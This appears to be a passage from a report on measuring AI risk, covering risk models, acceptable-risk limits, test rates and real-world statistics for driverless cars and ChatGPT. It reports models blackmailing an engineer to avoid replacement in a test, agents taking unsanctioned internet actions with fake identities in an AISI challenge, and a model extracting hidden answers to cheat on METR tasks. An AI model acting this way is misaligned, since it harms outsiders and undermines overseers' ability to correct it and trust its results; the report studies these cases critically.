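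Some modellers start from past disasters. Researchers compiled data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls roughly followed a power law, meaning that attacks became rarer by the same factor with each tenfold increase in deaths. This pattern forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. titotal extended the line to a death toll equal to the whole human population and got a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction within 50 years.

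He did this to show why nobody should trust the answer. The data cover about three powers of ten in deaths, and he had to extend the line across another seven. If the line curved down very slightly, the probability could be at least 1,000 times lower. The slope had also changed during the 50 years, with an exponent that ranged from 1.5 to 3. Two lines with those slopes that start from the same point at the edge of the data differ by a factor of about 30 billion after seven more powers of ten.

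The method works even worse for AI. There have been far too few deaths from AI to fit a reliable line, and titotal expects that any line would give a very low probability of extinction. That estimate would apply to today's systems, but most of the worry is about future ones. People will also respond to AI in ways that no one can predict from past deaths.

### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks give modellers more to work with, because they already happen and their costs are limited. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Many of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage risks from AI. They calculated the expected loss from each kind of attack as follows:

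> yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker each year × chance of success × damage per success

If 100 groups each try 50 attacks a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $500,000, the yearly loss is $50 million. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the loss would be about $253 million, roughly five times as much. The chance of success itself depends on several steps, because the attacker may have to enter a network, run a malicious program and move to other computers. Murray and colleagues treated an attack as a failure if any required step failed.

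| Input | Where it came from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and losses without AI | Data from police, governments, security companies and the media, reviewed by an expert | Attackers rarely report failures, and victims often keep quiet |
| What AI can do | Scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill | Neither test measures how well AI can deceive people |
| How much that ability helps attackers | Nine cybersecurity experts for one kind of attack, and an AI model for the other eight | No data connect test scores to real attacks |

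The experts considered ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. They estimated how each part of the attack would change if AI could solve hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. Each expert made up to 50 estimates, in two rounds with a discussion in between. This process was too slow to repeat for every kind of attack, so Murray and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts and used its answers for the other kinds.

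They then ran Monte Carlo simulations. Each run draws a random value for every input from the range an expert considers plausible, then multiplies the values. Many runs together give a range of possible losses instead of a single figure. In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss. In all nine, an AI that could solve every task they had chosen from the two tests would raise it well above the level for current AI.

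The two exceptions, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, are weak evidence that AI made those attacks less harmful. Some of the AI estimator's estimates did assume that current tools would hinder attackers. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original data, which lowered the average by removing some of the most expensive cases.

The size of the increase is very uncertain even for the ransomware attacks that the human experts considered. Their estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as high as the AI estimator's. The experts and the AI agreed closely about probabilities, but the AI's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If three such quantities were each 70% lower, their product would be about 37 times smaller. In the human estimates, a few extreme cases also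 accounted for so much of the expected loss that the mean was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but think the models could help defenders decide what to work on first. That seems fair if the ranking doesn't depend on how the AI estimator handled uncertainty. The models also leave out improvements in defence and assume attackers can use AI without any safeguards. If losses turn out lower than expected, it will be hard to tell whether AI helped attackers less than the experts thought or whether defenders adapted. Even so, people can compare these estimates with real losses every year.

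### Limits for acceptable risk

Nuclear engineers compare calculated risks with numerical limits. American regulators, for example, aim for less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit works similarly. Engineers in both industries have long records of how often parts fail, and they can test new parts before relying on them.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. If a model can do something dangerous in a test, the company adds safeguards it has chosen in advance. Murray and colleagues object that because nobody calculates the risk, nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. They want regulators to set limits on expected harm. But people can observe a test result, while estimates of expected harm currently depend on guesses about what the result means. A regulator could use a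 rough risk model to decide which abilities should require safeguards, and use tests to decide when a company has to add them.

A limit on risk also reflects what people get in return for taking it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, except perhaps in an emergency. Applying a limit from nuclear power to AI would also carry over judgements about the value of electricity and about accidents that most people survive.

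#### The Compton constant

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI. They named it after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story they call apocryphal, he supported the first nuclear test after estimating that the chance of it igniting the atmosphere was less than 3 in 100,000. The news site dev.ua, retelling a Guardian report, gives Compton's estimate as slightly less than one in 3 million, about 90 times lower.

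Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the constant before they release such a system. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He also hopes that results from several companies using the same method would create political pressure for safety measures. To share a method, companies would at least have to state their assumptions.

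Tegmark's own estimate is 90%, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). That figure has much weaker support than a calculation about the atmosphere, which could use established physics. Tegmark and his students studied how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, but they acknowledge that their test settings are simplified. Someone would have to apply their method in more realistic settings before it could give an estimate of the constant.

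The constant also covers only one attempt to keep control. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of failure, the chance of still being in control would fall to half after 69 attempts. Tegmark and his students therefore propose also measuring a "control half-life". A limit of 1% could be strict or reckless depending on whether it applied to each system, each year or the whole future.

#### When the estimate could be wrong by orders of magnitude

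Suppose a government set a limit of one in a million for the chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070. Carlsmith's lowest figure, about 1%, is 10,000 times that limit. Even if that figure were 1,000 times too high, the true risk would still be ten times the limit. So an imprecise estimate can show that a risk is unacceptable if the estimate is far enough above the limit.

This will convince only people who agree on roughly how large the error could be. titotal describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean of those extremes is 5%, and their geometric mean is one in a million. If the limit were 1 in 100,000, AI would pass using the geometric mean but fail using the arithmetic mean.

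Showing that a risk is below a strict limit is harder. Suppose a company calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its calculation contains a serious mistake and the risk is really 1%. The overall risk is then

> 0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake is also very generous for a calculation about AI systems that nobody has built. Strict limits are therefore better at giving reasons to stop than at giving permission to proceed. A company that calculates its own risk will also be tempted to choose inputs that keep it below the limit, so outsiders would have to check them.

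A model can still help compare safeguards when nobody trusts its estimate of the total risk. If a safeguard halves the chance of one step in Carlsmith's chain and leaves the others unchanged, it halves the total risk, whether that was 5% or 0.05%. A regulator could use this to choose between two safeguards that cost the same. To decide whether either is worth its cost, the regulator would still need a rough idea of the total risk.

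## Rates measured in tests of AI systems

Tests of AI systems replace some of the guesses in a risk model with measured rates. Testers give a system the same task many times and record how often it does something harmful. The resulting percentage is a frequency rather than a degree of belief, but it applies only to the scenarios the testers chose.

Suppose a crash-test dummy suffers serious injuries in nine tests out of ten. Nobody would conclude that nine drives in ten will injure the driver, because very few drives end at a concrete wall. To get a rate for ordinary use, one also needs to know how often the situation arises:

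> rate in use = share of uses in which the situation arises × rate of harm in that situation

The percentage of test runs in which a model behaves badly is a base rate for ordinary use only if the test scenarios represent ordinary use, and people who test for dangerous behaviour usually choose unusual scenarios on purpose. If a model behaves badly in 90% of test runs, there will be about 0.9 bad outcomes per million real conversations if one conversation in a million resembles the test, and about 900 if one in a thousand does. The test doesn't measure how often such conversations occur, and even the 90% will be wrong for them if they differ from the scenario in ways that matter.

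### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on its new model, Claude Opus 4, describes a test in which the model read emails at a fictional company. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. According to a passage the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the testers had also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that the replacement was more capable and shared the model's values. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* adds that earlier models had done so less often.

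Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as sending pleas to the people making the decision.

A month later Anthropic published results for models from several companies. eWeek's *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be* gives blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The earlier report had given 84% for the same Claude Opus 4 model, so a blackmail rate depends on the scenario as well as the model. According to the TechCrunch report *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, Anthropic cautioned that the test made blackmail the only way for a model to protect its goals, and that it did not consider the behaviour typical or likely in the ways people used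 these models.

Some reports soon changed what the 96% was a share of. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), in Fortune, correctly gave it as the highest rate among the models and explained near the top that the experiments left them few options. *Anthropic finds* (Çelebi, 2025) changed it to 96% of top AI models, a share of models instead of runs. NDTV wrote that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed developers in "96% of scenarios", which implies that it faced many different situations and chose blackmail in nearly all of them. An accurate version is hardly longer: "In a scenario that left it few other options, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96% of runs."

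In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) asked in May for the public to get an explanation along with such results. One thing to explain is that an artificial test doesn't necessarily exaggerate the danger. eWeek reports that models chose blackmail 55.1% of the time when they judged the scenario real, and 6.5% when they judged it a test. If models behave better when they recognise a test, test rates could be too low. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models' judgements weren't randomly assigned. A model that was going to refuse anyway may have been more likely to call the scenario a test.

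The blackmail rates show that several leading models would threaten someone without being asked to. That is a good reason not to let such a model read a company's email and send messages unsupervised, even though the tests can't show how often it would cause trouble.

### Nuclear weapons in 20 games out of 21

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. On each turn, both sides chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Payne reported that 95% of the games included tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives the count as 20 of the 21 games.

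A game counted towards the 95% if either side used such a weapon on any turn, and games lasted about 16 turns on average. Each model played 14 sides, including both sides in a game against itself, so readers can convert Payne's percentages for each model into the number of sides that used the weapons.

| What is counted | Tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Games in which at least one side used it | 20 of 21 (95%) |
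| All sides | 32 of 42 (76%) |
| Claude's sides | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Gemini's sides | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| GPT-5.2's sides | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| GPT-5.2's sides in games without a deadline | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| GPT-5.2's sides in games with a deadline | 8 of 8 (100%) |

The last two rows show how much a rate can depend on the choice of scenarios. Payne used nine games without a deadline and twelve with one. If he had used only the nine, GPT-5.2 would have looked like the cautious model. He couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was played both with and without one.

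The rules also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a large enough gain won the game. Some nuclear actions became more severe by accident, which caused both of the all-out nuclear wars that GPT-5.2 started. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings.

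Nobody knows how people would have played the same games, so the 95% can't show that AI is more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. A human comparison is feasible, since *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes a three-hour nuclear crisis game for human experts in which the researchers experimentally vary parts of the scenario. Payne also cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That study supports the worry better than the 95% does, though it tested older models.

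The same figure, 95%, describes two different findings. Both sides used nuclear signalling, which covers threats and alerts, in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21. The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), seems to contradict the newspapers because it mentions only the signalling. Someone who read only that headline would have missed the more alarming finding about weapon use.

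Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) changed the denominator in its headline. The models made about 650 moves, and Payne analysed the responses to 268 that were nuclear in some sense, including alerts, so nuclear moves of any kind probably made up less than half of the total. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) concluded that "AI likes nukes (for now)", but also quoted Payne's remark that no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos. He was more concerned about AI that advises human strategists.

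In the test, the models made the decisions themselves, which is different from advising leaders. Lohn cites the 95% as an example of a measured frequency that slightly reduces ignorance. Experts still don't know how much leaders would defer to an AI's suggestions, or how closely a game between two powers modelled on 1958–1962 resembles a world with several nuclear rivals.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

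In July 2026, AI agents targeted real people during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve hacking challenges in simulated networks. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

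AISI catalogued 19 such actions. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine runs. The same events can produce very different figures:

| Way of counting | Result | Impression it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one unsanctioned action | 10 of 122 (8%) | An occasional problem with AI agents |
| Actions per 100 runs | 16 | Twice as common, if a reader takes it for a share of runs |
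| Runs of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) | A frequent problem with one model |
| Runs of GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) | A rare event |
| Runs of the other five models | 0 of 44 | No problem |
| Connected lines of activity | A few | One remarkable episode with some lesser ones |

The 8% figure is a fair summary of all 122 runs, but it depends on how many runs each model got. If all 122 had used Mythos 5 and it had behaved as before, the figure would have been 21%. The zero rate for the other models also offers only limited reassurance, because they averaged about nine runs each. A model that took such actions in a quarter of its runs would still have a 7.5% chance of taking none in nine runs.

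A standard calculation would put the underlying rate between about 4% and 15%, but that assumes the runs were independent. They weren't, as the last row of the table shows. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Without that agent's run, there might have been fewer than ten cases.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the classifiers, the filters that AI companies use to block dangerous hacking. No one had told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules, though other agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. The 8% is a relevant but rough warning for AI laboratories and their testing partners, for whom similar settings have been common practice. Ordinary customers use models with the filters on, and AISI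 says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside the test conditions.

*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) has a title that may make readers imagine an AI breaking out of its laboratory. AISI stresses that no agent escaped its test environment and that the agents were pursuing their assigned task. Schneier's term "genie behavior" describes this better, since a genie grants a wish in a way the person who made it never wanted. Scientific American reported the number of runs, the number of actions and the test conditions together, so readers could interpret the figures.

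### One model, three time horizons

A test result can depend on how testers score what a model did, even when everyone agrees about what it did. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

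GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same setup. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
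| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, although all three describe the same model's behaviour. The interval for the middle estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work, mostly because so little data remained after METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating. The longest tasks take about a day, so any longer horizon is extrapolated from the curve. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

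The usual rule is right for an employer who wants work done as specified, because a stolen answer is useless to him. Someone worried about hacking might be more interested in the cheating itself, since finding a flaw in the test takes some skill. But cheating is still not success at the original task, so "over 270 hours" would be a poor headline figure even for this reader.

A 50% horizon of 11 hours measures a model's ability at software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it doesn't mean the model can run unattended for 11 hours. It also doesn't mean the model is dangerous half the time, because the harm a model could do also depends on what it tends to do, who is using it and what access it has. The 50% threshold is a convention that doesn't suit every use. A hospital couldn't rely on software that fails half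 the time, but a criminal who can keep trying might accept one success in ten.

METR therefore based its judgement about risk on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI abilities. From these it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models and could not fully automate AI research. In an earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had relied on both a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and the absence of any worrying change in how OpenAI built or trained the model.

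The cheating rate alone isn't a reliable measure of danger, because a fall in the rate could be good or bad news. METR was somewhat reassured that the bad behaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model showed much less of it, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

### Novices with and without a chatbot

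*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models, with the models' safety classifiers off. Participants worked for eight weeks on tasks that together represent the main steps in producing a virus.

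In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the people without them. Most of the successes in the first group would therefore probably have happened without AI. Without a control group, the 68.8% figure would have suggested that AI can turn most amateurs into competent laboratory workers.

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose completing all three core tasks as their primary measure. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes would have given the AI group the higher rate. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, that interval corresponds to about 2 to 17 successes per 100 people with AI.

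An effect was hard to detect in the trial because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. Experts and superforecasters in a companion study had predicted 12% and 27%. At the low rate that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. This analysis uses more of the data, but they chose it after the trial, and the interval still includes no effect and a moderate disadvantage. People with language models also tended to get further through each task, which makes a modest benefit more believable.

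A fair headline would be:

> Mid-2025 chatbots gave lab novices no clear advantage in trial, but a sizeable benefit remains possible

An unfair one would be:

> AI makes amateurs 42% better at building viruses

The second headline presents the middle of a wide interval as a finding. It also omits the primary result and equates success at separate, partly simplified tasks with the ability to build a virus. The headline "AI is no help to bioterrorists, trial proves" would be just as unfair, because a small trial that detects no difference doesn't show that there is none.

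The date belongs in the headline because the participants mostly used models available in June 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived only in the final weeks. More than a year later, both the models and people's skill in using them have changed. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The result is good evidence that high scores on written biology tests didn't carry over to a beginner's laboratory work in the summer of 2025, and repeating the study with current models would show whether that is still true.

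### When a test rate is informative

Comparisons between models are usually more reliable than the rates themselves. If two models face the same artificial scenario, with the same prompt and scoring, the artificiality affects both. A company choosing between them can learn something from blackmail rates of 96% and 79% even if it doesn't expect to see either rate in actual use. The comparison is less reliable if one model is better at recognising tests.

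The denominator needs a unit, since "95%" could mean 95% of games, sides or moves. A baseline shows how much of the behaviour is due to AI. In the biology trial, the baseline was a group without language models, and in a war game it would be human players in the same crisis.

A confidence interval shows how much of a result could be luck. If Payne's 21 games were a random sample of similar games, 20 out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate from 76% to nearly 100%. But the interval would apply only to games with the same mixture of scenarios. GPT-5.2's count went from one of six sides in games without a deadline to all eight in games with one. Nobody could have foreseen that change from an interval calculated only from the games without a deadline.

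## Rates measured in AI systems in use

Counting the harm that AI systems do in ordinary use avoids the problem of artificial scenarios. Driverless cars suit this method best because they do one well-defined job, American operators have to report crashes to the government, and human drivers on the same streets provide a base rate for comparison. Few other uses of AI have all three advantages.

### Waymo and human drivers

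Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The totals in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

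| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Anyone injured, at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Anyone injured, front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include cases where another driver ran into the back of its car.

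Three serious crashes is a small count, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 85% to 99% for the reduction in serious crashes, and 79% to 85% for crashes with any injury. Missing police reports could affect the result more than chance does. Waymo needs the police report to classify a crash as serious, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one in time. Six more serious crashes would lower the estimated reduction from 95% to about 84%.

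The result also depends on the human benchmark. Waymo took crashes and mileage from state records where it operates, included only passenger vehicles on the types of road being compared (which exclude freeways), and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in the Phoenix one. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below the local benchmark but only 66% below Phoenix's.

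Waymo also raised the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for crashes not reported to the police, which the government estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Comparing crash rates can also mislead if one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a driverless fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look about three-quarters more dangerous than it is.

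In Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*, David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative objects that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, and Waymo couldn't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an insurance study over 25.3 million miles that took the age of the cars into account. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The drivers in Zipper's equivalent trips would have to be more than five times as safe as the average driver on the same streets to cancel an 82% reduction. His objection is a better reason to doubt the exact percentage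 than to doubt that Waymo's cars injure fewer people.

#### Why deaths need more miles

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough to establish a difference from human drivers. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet that was exactly as safe would still have about a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without one. So even a fleet with no fatal crashes would have to drive 300 million miles before its record was good statistical evidence of any improvement. For injury crashes, which human drivers have at a rate of 3.77 per million miles, the same test would take only 0.8 million miles.

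Measuring the size of the improvement takes even longer. A rate is accurate to within about 20% after around 100 events, and a fleet with one fatal crash per 200 million miles would need to drive 20 billion miles to reach that number. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) could already detect moderate-to-large differences in minor collisions after only 6.1 million miles, driven with trained operators in the cars. Waymo's injury record is also encouraging evidence about deaths, but a fleet could avoid most ordinary crashes and still fail in the rare situations that kill people.

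### Tesla's changing reference class

Tesla sells driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. According to Tesla's fine print, quoted in Carrier Management (2026), FSD requires "active driver supervision". Because FSD's crash rate reflects both the software and the person supervising it, it doesn't measure how safe the software would be alone.

In November 2025 Tesla claimed that cars using FSD had seven times fewer major collisions. Philip Koopman's critical review, *New Tesla FSD safety data*, shows that the size of the advantage depends heavily on which cars FSD is compared with. On highways, cars using FSD went 8.9 million miles per major collision, compared with 1.5 million for the average American vehicle, which makes FSD look 5.9 times as safe. But Teslas that people drove themselves, with the other safety features on, went 5 million miles per major collision,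 which makes FSD look only 1.8 times as safe. The remaining factor of 3.3 comes from comparing Teslas and their owners with the average vehicle, which is more than 12 years old.

Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct, and it is, but 1.8 isn't the effect of FSD either. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and they probably choose easier miles. It reportedly turns off in sun glare, which would add some of the hardest moments to the human drivers' record. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the software was on within five seconds before impact, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A crash ten seconds after the driver took over would therefore appear in the federal count but not in Tesla's.

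Another problem with the comparison with the national average is that the two figures count different kinds of crashes. Tesla counts crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, while its national figure counts the broader group of crashes after which at least one vehicle needed towing. Tesla argues that the towing data come closest to its own measure. Senator Markey's office (2026) replies, in a letter to the federal road safety regulator, that the government also has data on airbags.

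The mix of roads can change a crash rate even when neither highways nor other roads become more dangerous. Electrek points out that Tesla's older reports on Autopilot, its simpler system, compared mostly highway miles with a national average for all roads. The mix can also make Tesla's figures look worse. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic's newsletter, notes that city driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in about a year. Tesla estimates that the average car nationally has a major collision every 505,000 miles off the highway and every 1.5 million miles on it. At those rates, the change in mix alone would raise the overall crash rate by 7%.

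A careless comparison can also make Tesla look worse than it is. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles, or once every 57,000. According to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*, Tesla says the average American has one minor crash every 229,000 miles, which made the robotaxis seem four times as dangerous as people. But robotaxi operators have to report any contact that causes damage, while human drivers report far fewer of their minor crashes. The same method would make Waymo, with one crash every 98,000 miles, more than twice as dangerous as human drivers, although it injures far fewer people. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing Tesla's robotaxis with Waymo's is fairer because both companies report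 under the same rule, but 14 crashes in one city are too few to show how much worse Tesla's are.

### ChatGPT users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that include "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The post doesn't give the number of users, but the Australian Psychological Society put it above 800 million a week, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

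Journalists used the two forms to opposite effect. The American television station KTNV repeated OpenAI's description of such conversations as rare and gave the 0.15% figure. *ChatGPT*, an article on the German technology site heise online, began with "millions of people" who talk to the chatbot about suicidal plans every week, which overstates the 1.2 million. The percentage is the right form for describing a typical user, while deciding how much effort the problem deserves calls for the number of people.

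The percentage also depends on the period measured. In a stable group of users, the yearly figure would be 0.15% if the same people showed these signs every week, and nearly 8% if different people did each week. OpenAI also reports that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Unlike the 0.15% figure, this one includes implicit signs and is a share of messages rather than users.

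OpenAI warns that these are initial estimates and that it has to accept some false alarms from its detection system. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.1% of users and OpenAI didn't correct for it, two-thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. The system surely also misses some people, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

OpenAI added that an update had reduced undesired responses in conversations about self-harm and suicide by about 65%. This is a relative reduction, and the post doesn't give the rate in ordinary use before or after the update. The updated model gave undesired responses in 9% of deliberately difficult test conversations, but readers can't infer from this how many of the 1.2 million people got an undesired response.

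#### Cause, attraction or relief

Comparing the 0.15% with the rate in the general population would not show whether ChatGPT harms or helps its users. Suppose a survey found the same signs in 0.1% of people in a given week. The rate among users could be higher because ChatGPT made some of them worse, or because people in distress are more likely to seek it out. It might even help them. If 0.2% of users were in distress when they first turned to it, and a quarter of those recovered because of it, the rate would still be 0.15%. A rate below the population's would also be inconclusive, because some people may hide from a chatbot what they would tell an anonymous survey.

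A randomised trial could separate these explanations. Researchers could recruit people willing either to use a chatbot or to go without one, give a random half of them access for several months, and then question both groups, outside the chatbot, about their mental health. Distressed people would be about equally common in both groups at the start, so a large later difference would be the effect of access. Both groups would need the same crisis support.

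A trial would be difficult because it would need almost 300,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.18%. OpenAI could run one that large by randomly assigning users to two versions of ChatGPT, but this would show only which version was better for them, not whether they would be better off with neither. Independent researchers could study far fewer people by measuring symptoms such as low mood, which vary among all participants, but they would learn less about suicide.

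### Counts of incidents

A count of incidents doesn't have a denominator, so it can rise for several reasons:

> recorded incidents = uses × risk per use × share of incidents that someone records

If AI use doubles and the share of incidents that get recorded rises from 20% to 40%, the incident count quadruples with no change in the risk per use. If the risk per use halved, the count would still double. A wider definition of "incident" would raise it further. A database that collects cases from the news will also grow when editors become more interested in AI.

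Tesla's crash reports show how hard it can be to measure a rate for a system in use. Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* gives 207 reports for May 2026, more than the 157 for all of 2021. By 2026, Tesla had many more cars on the road, and drivers used the software for far more miles. Nobody outside the company can check whether the rate per mile rose or fell, because Tesla doesn't publish mileage that others can audit. The regulator doesn't require Tesla to publish it, and says that the crash data are not adjusted for distance driven.

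The known total can also rise long after the events. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes an investigation that in November identified three more deadly crashes. This corrects the record but doesn't show that the software became more dangerous that month.

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are even harder to turn into a rate. The three at Anthropic and the OpenAI system's attack on Hugging Face happened during tests, so they aren't a sample of customers' use. Nobody has published how many runs gave an equally capable agent a similar task and a similar chance of reaching the internet. The companies may have missed other cases, and an attack by many agents could count as one incident or hundreds.

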